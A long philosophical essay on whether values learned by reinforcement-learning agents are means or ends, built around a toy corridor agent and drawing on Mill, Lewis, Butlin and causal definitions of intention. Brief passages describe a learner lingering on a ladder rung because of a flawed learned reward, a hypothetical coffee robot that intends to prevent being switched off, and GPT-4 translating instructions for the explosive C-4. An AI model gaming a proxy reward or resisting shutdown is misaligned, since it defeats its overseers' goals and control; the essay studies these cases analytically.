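The idea that a value can become independent of its source is older than functionalism. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill claims that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. He therefore has to explain why some people desire virtue for its own sake. He answers that people first want virtue because it brings pleasure or protects them from pain, and then, by association, come to want it for itself, at which point it has become part of their happiness.

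Mill supports this with the example of money, which is originally worth only what it will buy. But some people want to have money more than they want to spend it, and this desire can grow while their desires for the things money buys are fading. A miser's past explains how he came to value money this way, but how he feels and acts today shows that money is now an end for him.

The psychologist Gordon Allport turned this kind of change into a general theory of adult motivation. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he grants that adult motives have a history but denies that the history still drives them. In one of his examples, a man may first have come to love the sea because he earned his living as a sailor. He is now a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea, so the need to earn a living can't be what sustains the longing.

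Mill and Allport both treat "began as a means" as a claim about the past and "is now an end" as a claim about the present, and the definition of a terminalized goal combines the two. But their evidence for the second claim is hard to apply to the corridor example. The banker's longing persists although he can learn, reflect and find other things to enjoy. With learning off, the end-reward agent's table would also persist if the reward at the exit stopped, but so would any numbers a programmer had typed in. A value that lasts only because nothing can change it isn't autonomous in any interesting sense. With learning on, the agent's values would fall to zero if the reward stopped.

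### Forecasts and rewards

If only present function counts, functionalists need to explain how means and ends differ in their present roles. One precise proposal is to distinguish them by how the agent uses a number. A forecast already covers everything that follows, so the agent should read it once. A reward covers a single step, so an agent that maximises reward adds it to the rewards of later steps.

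The two uses give different results even in the corridor. The end-reward agent's value of 0.81 for room 1 already includes the discounted reward at the exit. Adding up its stored values along the walk as if they were rewards would give 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.43, which counts the same reward three times. An agent that tried to maximise this sum would have a reason to stay in the building, because each extra step there would add to it.

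Marklund and colleagues give an exact definition of this kind of mistake. Let r be the true reward and V\* the value of each state under the best policy. A substitute reward function r̂, called a proxy, *conflates* reward and value if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV\*

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β greater than 0 and at most 1. The *degree of conflation*, β, measures how far the proxy has moved from reward towards value. At β = 1, value has replaced reward entirely. The definition allows for c and k because rescaling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, doesn't change which policies are better. Marklund and colleagues judge policies by average reward per step, without discounting, so V\* measures how much more or less reward than the average a state leads to.

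In their three-state example, the "common state" has a reward of 0, the "instrumental goal" has a reward of −1, and the "terminal goal" has a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε on each step. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal, which leads straight back to the common state.

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01, and suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 1 at the instrumental goal. An agent that keeps pursuing the terminal goal spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal, so a full cycle averages 102 steps.

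| Policy | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 1 | −1 |
| Keep pursuing the terminal goal | (1 + 20) / 102 ≈ 0.21 | (−1 + 20) / 102 ≈ 0.19 |

A learner that maximises the proxy will therefore stay at the instrumental goal, even though the proxy's degree of conflation is only about 0.10. With these values of M and ε, staying is the best policy whenever that degree is above about 0.06.

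Marklund and colleagues prove in their first theorem that this can happen with any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, when M is greater than 9/β² and ε is less than β/3. For β = 0.1, the proof covers only values of M above 900, but the case with M = 20 shows that the failure can occur well below that. The theorem applies only to this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and an agent can linger in states that are valuable only for what they lead to.

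They find a likely instance in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents to play Atari games using learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely because the learned reward function rewarded it for being there. Marklund and colleagues caution that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases like this one.

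Using information about value as a reward need not cause this problem. Marklund and colleagues cite a result by Knox and colleagues (2024) that the best policies stay the same if the exact optimal advantages replace the rewards. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, so an agent gains nothing by lingering somewhere good. (Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantages.)

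Marklund and colleagues discuss reward models of human goals, so applying their distinction to an agent's own critic is an inference. A critic's values would function as rewards if another part of the agent, or a later stage of training, maximised their sum. Both corridor agents instead look up the values of neighbouring rooms, compare them and move. By this criterion the values are forecasts in both agents, even though the room-reward agent's trainer rewarded it in every room. If a programmer copied either agent's table into a new learner as its reward function, the rooms would become ends for that learner.

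The criterion distinguishes forecasts from rewards, but it can't separate the means and ends that a single forecast combines. In the end-reward agent, the value of room 3 reflects a reward that comes on the next step, and the value of room 1 reflects the same reward two steps later. The agent uses both values in the same way.

### Values in how an agent divides up possibilities

Looking only at how an agent uses its stored values may leave out some of what it values. Aronowitz describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Her feelings and choices are now secular, but when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and she still counts days from sunset. Aronowitz argues that, in one sense, Masha still values parts of her old life, because asking "meat or dairy?" can lead to a different meal from asking "spicy or not?"

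One could reply that the way an agent divides up its options merely reflects values it holds elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for a maze-walking robot whose designer sets the rewards and then works out the most useful way to represent the maze, but she thinks it fails for people, whose divisions have other sources. In an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018), people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion.

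This is good evidence that people's divisions don't all come from their current rewards. It is weaker evidence that the divisions are values, since a language could affect how people see events without affecting what they care about. Aronowitz says she knows of no experiment on whether people's past values survive in their present divisions.

She also describes Hamza, who always chooses the option that helps birds most. But when he buys windows, he compares only single and double panes, although he knows that the coating matters more to birds. If he regularly plans like this, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds. Someone else might say that he cares about them fully but plans badly. The two descriptions lead to different advice, because only Aronowitz would accept that Hamza could reasonably resolve the conflict by caring less about birds. But they don't obviously predict different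 behavior.

If Aronowitz is right, two agents can have equal critics without having equal values. Suppose one agent divides the corridor into three rooms, while another also distinguishes lit rooms from dark ones but stores the same value for the lit and dark versions of each room. They assign the same number to every situation and walk the same way, so they are equivalent at level 3, but not at level 4, because the second agent's table has six entries and the first's has three. If learning resumed, only the second could come to prefer lit rooms.

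Her argument doesn't distinguish between the original corridor agents, which both use the three rooms their programmer chose. It is also compatible with the view that only the present counts, since Masha's upbringing affects her current values only through planning habits she still has.

### Whether three numbers can be a means or an end

All these views may attribute too much to a simple critic, whose cached values may be neither instrumental nor terminal. Someone who eats spinach for her health believes that spinach is healthy, and would normally stop wanting it if she changed her mind. The end-reward agent has only the number 0.81 and no belief that room 1 leads to the exit, so it seems wrong to say that it values the room as a means. It seems equally wrong to say that the room-reward agent values the room as an end. A person's ends guide her search for ways to achieve them and persist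 when one plan fails, but the three numbers in the agent's table don't guide any search.

Dennett would reject the demand for an explicit belief. He compares rules of thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which govern the design of a bird's wing although nothing in the wing represents them. Similarly, an agent could act as if it valued a room as a means without representing the connection. But this reply doesn't help much in the corridor, where three instructions describe everything the agent does and "it heads for the exit" is hardly shorter. In a building with a thousand rooms, the same phrase could replace a thousand instructions. By Dennett's standard, there would be more reason to say that an agent in the larger building wants to leave, even if it worked in exactly the same way.

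A functionalist could also point to the learning rule. In the sum R + γV(S′), the stored value stands in for future rewards, so it functions as a forecast even though the agent has no beliefs. This gives the critic more structure to appeal to than a table of values alone. However, the stored values function this way only while learning is on, and they do so in both corridor agents.

The most defensible reply is to accept the objection for agents this simple. A functionalist who cares about internal roles need not find means and ends in every critic. She can look for them in agents that plan with a model of their surroundings and would stop valuing room 1 once they learned that it led nowhere. Devaluation tests check for roughly this in animals. But she must then say how much structure is enough, and Block could not do this even for intelligence.

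*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* offers a different reason to deny that AI systems have ends of their own. It says that design, training and deployment impose their ends from outside, much as a carpenter and a sleeper give a bed its purpose. On this view, more internal structure would not change this. Functionalists can reply by applying to ends what Block says about intelligence. He says that if a machine could learn and solve problems in general ways, its intelligence would be its own even though people built it, just as a child's intelligence is her own whatever her parents contributed.

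Richard Ngo, who writes about AI alignment, thinks the distinction between means and ends is confused even for agents with a lot of structure. He asks us to imagine sorting genes into "instrumental" ones, which help an organism reproduce, and "terminal" ones, which evolution passes on for their own sake. The genes that plants use to make chlorophyll have no special status as ends, though they might look terminal because they hardly ever change and other genes evolve in ways that help to pass them on. They evolved early, and so many other genes now depend on them that they are very hard to replace. Ngo thinks human values grow in a similar way, as early values give rise to strategies that become fixed and produce further strategies. He would describe goals by how much power they have over other goals and how easy they are to replace.

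Ngo's description explains well why a goal that began as a means can be hard to remove, but it is less clear that it eliminates the distinction between means and ends. If a person would give up spinach on learning that it was unhealthy, but would not give up health on learning that it required no spinach, then their desire for spinach depends on their desire for health in the way that the desire for a means depends on the desire for an end. Ngo's description allows this dependence to come in degrees, which the usual definitions don't.

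Even the end-reward agent has a simple version of this asymmetry while it is learning. If a programmer held the value of room 3 at zero and walked the agent through the corridor repeatedly, the values of rooms 2 and 1 would fall to zero. If the programmer held the value of room 1 at zero instead, the other two values would not change.

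## Philosophical argument: what would happen if the link to reward were cut

According to the counterfactual-dependence view, the asymmetry between room 3 and the earlier rooms is the whole difference between means and ends. An agent would drop an instrumental value once it no longer led to the further end, but would keep a terminal value even without such a link.

A clear advantage of this view is that a difference between two agents can be real without ever showing in their behavior. The agents can behave identically all their lives and still differ in what they would do if the link to reward were cut, even if nobody ever cuts it. The view then depends on what "would" means for a trained agent.

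### Three meanings of "if the link were cut"

| Counterfactual | What we suppose |
|---|---|
| Informed | The agent finds out about the cut but gets no further training |
| Relearning | The agent goes on learning after the cut |
| Never-rewarded | The trainer never gave the reward in the first place |

With people, the informed and relearning versions usually give similar results, because telling someone who eats spinach for her health that it doesn't improve her health is often enough to make her stop. The two versions give different results for an agent that can change its values only through new rewards.

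The never-rewarded version distinguishes the two corridor agents. If the trainers had given no reward in room 3, the end-reward agent would have finished with values of 0, 0 and 0, and the room-reward agent with 0.81, 0.9 and 0. This is true even at level 5, where the present agents do not differ at all. But we need the training log to work it out, and the answers differ only because the trainers did different things. Someone who bases the distinction between means and ends on this counterfactual has adopted the causal-history view. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) describes a common way of reading conditionals about how a thing would respond, which is to suppose that something happens at a certain time and hold the actual events before that time fixed. On this reading, "if the link were cut" leaves the agent's training as it was.

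The never-rewarded counterfactual can also give the wrong history. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy waits to throw his if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her throw, but her throw still broke it. To account for this, they ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown and Billy had still not thrown either. Suppose the end-reward agent's trainer similarly had a colleague ready to reward every room directly if the exit reward failed. Without the exit reward, the agent would have learned the same three values, although the exit reward in fact produced them. To correct for this, we have to know that the colleague never stepped in, which is another fact about the past.

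### The corridor after the exit reward stops

Suppose rewards come from a script outside the agents, and the script now gives no reward anywhere in the building. With learning off, both agents still walk from room 1 to the exit. Nobody can tell them about the change, because neither has an input that could receive that information.

Now turn learning on, with a step size of 0.5, and have someone lead each agent from room 1 to the exit. On the first walk, only room 3 changes:

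V(room 3) = 1 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 1) = 0.5

Room 2 keeps its value, because the agent updates it on entering room 3, before anything has gone wrong there. On the second walk, room 3 falls to 0.25 and the loss reaches room 2:

V(room 2) = 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9) = 0.675

Room 1 starts to fall on the third walk.

| Values of either agent | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
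| After one walk | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| After two walks | 0.81 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| After three walks | 0.709 | 0.45 | 0.125 |

If "would" means "would after relearning", every value lapses at the same rate in both agents. All the rooms are then means for both, even though one trainer rewarded each room directly. No value learned from an outside script could count as an end on this test, because all such values fade when the script stops.

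One could object that this cut removed too much, because the room-reward agent's values never depended on the exit. A fair test, on this view, would stop only the exit reward. But whether the room rewards stay in place when we change the building depends on where they come from.

### When the agent rewards itself

Suppose instead that each agent contains its own reward channel, as an animal does. The end-reward agent has a circuit that gives it a reward of 1 when it steps from room 3 into the open air. The room-reward agent has a circuit that gives it 0.81 for being in room 1, 0.9 for room 2 and 1 for room 3. A builder then adds a windowless storeroom beyond the exit, so room 3 no longer leads outdoors.

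The agents still have the same tables and the same movement rule, so they match at level 4. They fail to match at level 5 because their circuits differ. With learning on, their values diverge as soon as they leave room 1. The end-reward agent's value for that room stays at 0.81, whereas the room-reward agent's becomes

0.81 + 0.5 × (0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81) = 1.215

By the end of the first walk, the end-reward agent's values are 0.81, 0.9 and 0.5, and the room-reward agent's are 1.215, 1.35 and 1.

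An observer who watched only the agents' behaviour would need longer to tell them apart. Suppose we put both agents back in room 1 and let them follow their own movement rule. Each goes to room 2, finds that room 1 now has a higher value than room 3, and turns back. The end-reward agent does this eight times while its values fall, then goes on to room 3 and leaves. The room-reward agent's values keep rising, and it goes back and forth forever.

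On the relearning version of the view, the rooms are now means for the end-reward agent and ends for the room-reward agent. This matches what we would naturally say about their training, but the verdict comes from the agents' current circuits. If an engineer gave the room-reward agent a copy of the end-reward agent's circuit, the storeroom would affect both agents identically, and the rooms would be means for both. So the informed and relearning counterfactuals can never distinguish two agents at level 5, wherever we put the channel.

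Below level 5, the answer depends on where the agent ends and its surroundings begin. Lewis holds that a thing's dispositions must rest on its own intrinsic properties. In his example, Willie is a weak pacifist whose very big brother is neither weak nor a pacifist. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but Lewis attributes the protective disposition to the brother. An outside script that kept rewarding every room would be like the brother, because the script would make the room-reward agent's values persist, whereas if the circuit is inside the agent, the persistence is the agent's own.

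Lewis's principle doesn't settle where to draw the boundary, and Kenton and colleagues give reasons to doubt that there is a single correct place. In their method, a modeller first chooses which variables to include, then runs experiments to find out which of them are decisions and which are ends. Their example has three variables: a blueprint, the thermometer built from it and the accuracy of its readings. Accuracy is identified as the end when the model includes all three, but the thermometer is when accuracy is left out. Similarly, a model of the corridor that left out the reward could make a room look like an end.

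The same thing happens when a modeller divides a learner into parts. Kenton and colleagues consider a critic paired with an actor, the part that chooses actions. Modelled separately, the actor's end is a high number from the critic, and the critic's end is an accurate prediction. Reward is an end for neither. Modelled as one agent, the system has reward as its end. Both models are accurate, they argue, and differ only in detail. (They also describe a model that is simply wrong. If the modeller treats only the critic as an agent, the system appears not to be trying to influence reward at all.)

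This gives limited support to the idea that an observer supplies the distinction, since the observer picks the variables. But once the variables are fixed, experiments determine the answer, and the observer cannot change it by redescribing the agent.

### Definitions of intention and instrumental goals

Researchers who use causal models have tried to define "would" precisely. Their definitions differ over whether the trained policy, the training process or an idealised reasoner is supposed to adapt after the cut.

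Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the idea that someone who performs an action intends an outcome if he would not have performed it had it made no difference to that outcome. To find out what he would have done, they assume that he maximises expected utility, given his beliefs and a utility function. Let a be his action, O a set of outcome variables and a′ an alternative. He intends to affect O if O belongs to some set O′ for which

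EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O′ set to the values that a would have given it)

for the best alternative a′, and no smaller part of O′ meets this condition. In other words, once he could have those outcomes anyway, he would have no further reason to prefer a.

The definition describes an ideal reasoner whose ends are already written into his utility function. It does not refer to a trained policy or to retraining. To apply it to the corridor, we would first have to decide whether the room-reward agent's utility function assigns value to the rooms or to the exit, which is the question we wanted to answer.

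The modeller must also choose which alternatives to consider, and that choice can change what the agent is said to intend even when his beliefs and desires stay the same. In one of their examples, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, take another that pays the same and pleases his parents, or not work. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2 and working −1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, for a total of 7. If the alternative is not working, he would give up the job only if he got both the money and her admiration anyway, so he intends both. If the alternative is the other job, he would switch if he got her admiration anyway, because the other job would then be worth 5 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 9, so he intends only to impress her.

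Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this definition so that it applies to particular outcomes in particular circumstances. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well, he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the payout were guaranteed, but he would still have one if the car were certain to be destroyed. The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would skip either step if the result were guaranteed.

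Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. Everitt and colleagues (2021) use the same two conditions to identify instrumental goals, so the two concepts are closely linked. But again, the modeller has already specified the utility.

Their behavioural definition avoids this. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy, without assuming anything about its utility. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for a system that responds optimally to every intervention and changes policy only when it gains by doing so. They tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They told the model to make a user say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation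 towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, moved on to "banana". By their definition, it intended both. To separate the means from the end, an experimenter would also have to tell the model that "monkey" no longer leads to "banana" and see whether it still tries to get the user to say "monkey".

In this experiment the trained system adapts, since nobody retrained GPT-4 between prompts, so the test corresponds to the informed counterfactual. Kenton and colleagues, whose idea of an agent Ward and colleagues adopt, generally treat the training process as what adapts. The two readings give different answers about CoinRun, a video game in which an agent collects a coin that is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues (2022) placed the coin directly in front of a trained agent, which ignored it and kept going to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that this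 agent did not intend to get the coin, or at least that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for its policy. But when researchers varied the coin's position during training, the resulting agent did pursue it, so the training process adapts to the coin's position even though the first trained policy does not.

Kenton and colleagues offer the most direct test for telling means from ends. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

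0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the ice became so slippery that the mouse went the wrong way three-quarters of the time, going left would give it the same 0.7 and going right only 0.3. A mouse that had enough trials to learn this would switch. If an experimenter instead delivered the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ended up, changes in the ice would no longer affect its chance of getting the cheese, and it would stop adapting to them. Its position was therefore only a means. Getting the cheese is an end, because the mouse adapts to changes in where the cheese is, and no further effect of the cheese explains this.

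This test doesn't require anyone to write down the ends in advance, but the mouse must learn about each change. For a corridor agent, the test therefore corresponds to relearning and, like relearning, depends on where the reward channel is.

### When the test changes the value

The counterfactual-dependence view defines a value's status by what would happen under a test. Lewis discusses a general problem with definitions of this form, such as defining a fragile glass as one that would break if struck. Suppose a sorcerer is watching a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. The glass would not break, even though it is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line. Lewis calls a disposition *finkish* if testing it would make it vanish. A test could also create the disposition it is meant to detect.

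Values can also be finkish, in that cutting their link to reward can itself change them. Suppose a man collects stamps only as an investment, but a collapse in prices would shock him so much that he would start to love the album for its own sake. His interest would survive the cut, even though the stamps are only a means for him until then. Conversely, a woman might keep her promises for their own sake, but learning that promise-keeping helps nobody would embitter her so much that she would stop caring about it. Her value would lapse after the cut, even though she had not held it as a means to something else.

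Ward and colleagues found a possible case in GPT-4. The model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had intended to give the user this knowledge, since it changed its behaviour when told that the user already had it. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it. Or the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful, in which case the test altered the goals it was supposed to measure.

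Lewis solves this by holding fixed whatever property now underlies the disposition. The glass is fragile because it has some intrinsic property that, if the glass kept it while being struck, would combine with the blow to break the glass. Likewise, if prices collapsed while the reasoning that now supports the stamp collector's interest stayed the same, he would sell.

When we imagine cutting the link to reward, we should not hold everything about the agent fixed. Lewis points out that if a glass kept its entire intrinsic character when struck, it could not bend or vibrate, so it would never break. Similarly, if we held a corridor agent's whole table fixed, none of its values could lapse, and all of them would count as ends. We should let the table change and hold fixed only the learning rule and any internal reward channel. The repaired view therefore depends on identifying the mechanism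 that supports a value now, which brings it close to functionalism about internal roles.

*Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) points out that Lewis's account still doesn't handle *masking*, where something blocks the response but leaves the underlying property in place, as an antidote does with a poison. Switching off learning could be a mask. If the learning code is still installed but disabled, we can say that the end-reward agent's values are disposed to lapse but the switch prevents it. If an engineer copies only the table and the movement rule onto a new machine, nothing in the copy could make the values lapse. The two systems behave identically while learning is off. Lewis suspects that disputes about masking may only be about how we describe the cases. But the difference has practical consequences if the agent's owner might turn learning back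 on.

### Values with several supports

The value an agent places on something can survive a cut because that thing leads to more than one reward. Suppose room 2 has a second door, onto a balcony that also brings a reward of 1. If only the exit reward stops, an agent that relearns its route will go to the balcony, and room 2 will still be worth 0.9. Someone who tested only the link to the exit would wrongly conclude that the agent valued room 2 as an end. Mill's example of money carries the same risk, because money buys so many things that cutting any one link hardly affects its value.

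The definitions of intention deal with this by fixing several outcomes together. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, none of which would be enough alone. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5. If one benefit were guaranteed, the other two would be worth 8, so she would still donate. If two were guaranteed, the third would be worth only 4, so she wouldn't. Any two benefits therefore form a minimal set that, if guaranteed, would stop her from donating. Each benefit belongs to such a set, so she intends all three. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter, but that outcome belongs to no such set, so she doesn't intend it.

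The same method works for learned values. If a value survives when an experimenter cuts each link alone but lapses when they cut two together, it is a means to both ends. Testing every combination is hard in practice because ten links have 1,023 of them, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check them all even for CoinRun. If a value persists, the experimenter can therefore say only that it doesn't depend on the links tested so far.

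### Habit and ignorance

A value may also survive a cut because the agent is insensitive to everything, as both corridor agents are with learning off. Taken literally, the view implies that both agents value every room as an end. It also implies that a thermostat values switching on a heater as an end if it keeps doing so after someone has rewired the heater to cool the room. When an animal keeps working for an outcome that has become worthless, psychologists who run devaluation tests take this as a sign of habit, not of a new end.

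The best reply is that ends require more than persistence. In Kenton and colleagues' test, an agent values something as an end only if it continues to adapt its policy to changes in that thing after the thing no longer has further effects. The agent must also stop adapting when its own choices no longer have any effect. The frozen corridor agents never change their policy, so they fail the test. The room-reward agent with an internal circuit can pass it while learning is on. If a builder moved room 2 to another part of the building and cut it off from room 3, the agent could learn the new route and would still receive 0.9 on arriving. On this stricter version of the view, neither the frozen agents nor the thermostat have means or ends.

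An agent can adapt well and still fail to respond to the cut because it doesn't know about it. Ward and colleagues borrow a philosophical example in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to run over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was. An agent's intentions depend on how it takes the world to be. Similarly, if someone secretly removes the health benefits of spinach, a health-conscious person will keep eating it, but this doesn't make spinach one of her ends. To rule out ignorance, an experimenter would need independent evidence that the agent had registered the cut, such as a change in what it predicts will follow.

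## Philosophical argument: training history fixes what a value is for

The causal-history view holds that the learning or selection that produced a value determines what the value is for, even if nothing in the agent now depends on that past. It extends a theory about the functions of bodily organs. Of the three views, it is the only one on which two agents could be equivalent at level 5 and still value different things as ends.

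### Functions from selection

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. *Selected-effects theory*, which Butlin calls a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology and credits to Garson among others, holds that a trait's function is whatever effect caused traits of its type to persist. Animals today have hearts because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. The noise did not help them do so.

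Defining a trait's function by its history explains how the trait can fail. A heart that has stopped pumping still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. We can therefore say that it is malfunctioning, which is harder if we consider only what it does now.

Some things persist because of their effects without having a function. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Christopher Boorse replied with the example of a leaking gas hose that poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak persists because it poisons people, but that isn't its function. A defender of Wright's theory therefore has to say which histories give a thing a function.

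### From selection to learning

Natural selection didn't give anyone a liking for a particular café, so the theory has to cover learning to apply to most values. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose 2018 account Butlin follows, names particular processes that give rise to functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, rather than looking for a general principle that would exclude the hose. Either process can *stabilise* a feature, meaning that the feature persists because of its effects. Its function is then to bring about those effects. Shea groups the two processes because both produce complex systems that achieve their results reliably, often by using representations.

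Learning was already central to Fred Dretske's theory of action. In one of Butlin's illustrations of that theory, a bird exploring its surroundings happens to eat some red pellets, which taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects this state to pecking, partly because the state is correlated with red pellets. On Dretske's theory, the state now represents red pellets and the bird's pecking is an action.

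Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes two kinds of cause in such an explanation. An effect regularly follows its *triggering cause*, and a *structuring cause* is what makes the trigger produce that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Seeing a pellet triggers the bird's peck, and the bird's history with pellets explains why seeing one leads to pecking.

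In the corridor, the same event triggers the same step in both agents. Each is in room 1 and finds a higher number stored for room 2. Only the structuring causes differ. One agent has 0.9 in its table because of a reward at the exit, and the other has it because of a reward in room 2.

Daniel Dennett asked in 1991 why learning must establish the connection when evolution or a designer could establish the same one. An easy answer is that without the learning requirement, a thermostat would be an agent, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying on its own and suggests adding that agents need some independence from what their designers knew. He grants Dretske the requirement but does not claim to have justified it fully.

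### Butlin's account of goals

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories through training that compared its answers with the correct labels. Some pattern of activity inside it came to correlate with pandas, and training connected that pattern to the answer "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore satisfies Dretske's conditions, although it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

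Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. After each move, DQN received the change in the score and the next screen, but not the correct move. Its moves also affected which screens came next. A move that earned no points could be essential for reaching a position where points were available. Q-learning raised the value of such moves by passing credit back to them from the later points, so DQN came to make them because of what they led to.

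From this contrast Butlin derives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for being an agent:

1. The system responds differently to different inputs, at least some of the time, because of a process that involves learning.
2. That process is *sensitive to instrumental value*. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and it functions to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes.

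He also intends this as an account of goals, so that all agents have goals and nothing else does. The account gives the following verdicts.

| System | Agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | Yes | Learning passes credit back to earlier actions |
| Learner that builds a model and looks ahead several steps | Yes | It chooses actions for their later consequences |
| Learner that averages the total reward following each action | Yes | Later states affect those totals |
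| Planner whose programmer supplied the model | No | It doesn't learn |
| Learner choosing among slot machines with fixed odds | Generally no | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
| Reinforcement learner with learning switched off | Yes | Its outputs still result from the right kind of learning |
| Supervised mimic of a reinforcement learner | No | Its own learning ignored what actions lead to |

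One could instead define an agent as anything that can learn in this way, in which case a frozen system would no longer be an agent. Butlin finds this somewhat attractive but prefers to start from actions, which he defines by how they came about. On his view, an untrained learner that moves at random isn't yet acting. It becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and switching off learning afterwards doesn't change that explanation.

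The mimic is the hardest case for Butlin because it behaves exactly like an agent. If we know which action a reinforcement learner takes in every state, we can train a second system on those pairs of states and actions until it does the same. In a sense, the second system acts as it does because of instrumental value, since that is why the actions were in its training data. But its learning process only compared its outputs with those actions. Butlin says that talk of instrumental value would be merely "an interpretative gloss" on what the mimic learned to reproduce, whereas sensitivity to instrumental value is built into a reinforcement learner's algorithm.

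An opponent could reply that action depends on reasoning at the time of acting, so distant history is irrelevant. Butlin answers that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning before it responds, so the opponent has trouble explaining why only DQN is an agent. His answer will persuade only people who already think DQN is an agent. Someone who regards a cached value as a habit could say that neither system acts in the relevant sense.

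Butlin also distinguishes goals from functions. A feature of AlexNet can have the function of detecting pandas because training stabilised it for detecting them, but AlexNet as a whole has no goal. Goals belong to whole systems and set a standard for judging everything they do over an episode. He cautions that this is not an account of what it means for a person to have a goal in mind. An agent can therefore have the goal of getting reward, in his sense, without representing reward or caring about it.

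### The corridor on a historical view

The obvious way to apply selected effects to the corridor is to ask why each agent kept its value of 0.9 for room 2. The end-reward agent kept it because room 2 led to a reward at the exit, and the room-reward agent kept it because its trainer rewarded it for being in that room. On this reading, room 2 is a means for the first agent and an end for the second, and remains so at level 5.

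The same reading could settle whether the agents are making a mistake when they walk towards a bricked-up exit, a question Dennett's view left open. A defender of the historical view can say that the end-reward agent's values now malfunction, like a heart that has stopped pumping, because they persisted by leading the agent to an exit it can no longer reach. The room-reward agent's values never depended on the exit, so nothing has gone wrong with them.

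However, Butlin's account doesn't give this result. Q-learning promotes reward, so on this account the goal of any agent it trains is greater reward over an episode. If both corridor agents have goals, they have the same one, and both the rooms and the exit are means to it. Saying that the room-reward agent values the rooms themselves would require a further principle, perhaps that an agent's ends are whatever its rewards were given for, and Butlin doesn't defend such a principle.

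It is also unclear whether the room-reward agent has any goals on Butlin's account. Each of its training episodes ended in the room where it started, so it could not learn that being in one room affects which room comes next. Its training therefore resembles the slot-machine problem, and Butlin generally denies that agents that solve that problem have goals. But the agent's learning rule would have passed credit backwards if there had been any to pass, and Butlin locates the crucial sensitivity in the algorithm when he discusses the mimic. His account needs to specify whether a process must use information about consequences or only be able to use it.

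The mixed training regime, in which episodes end in rooms 1 and 2 only half the time, avoids this problem because it contains consequences to learn from. With its rewards of 0.405, 0.45 and 1, an agent's value for room 1 breaks down as

0.405 + (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.45) + (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1) = 0.405 + 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.81

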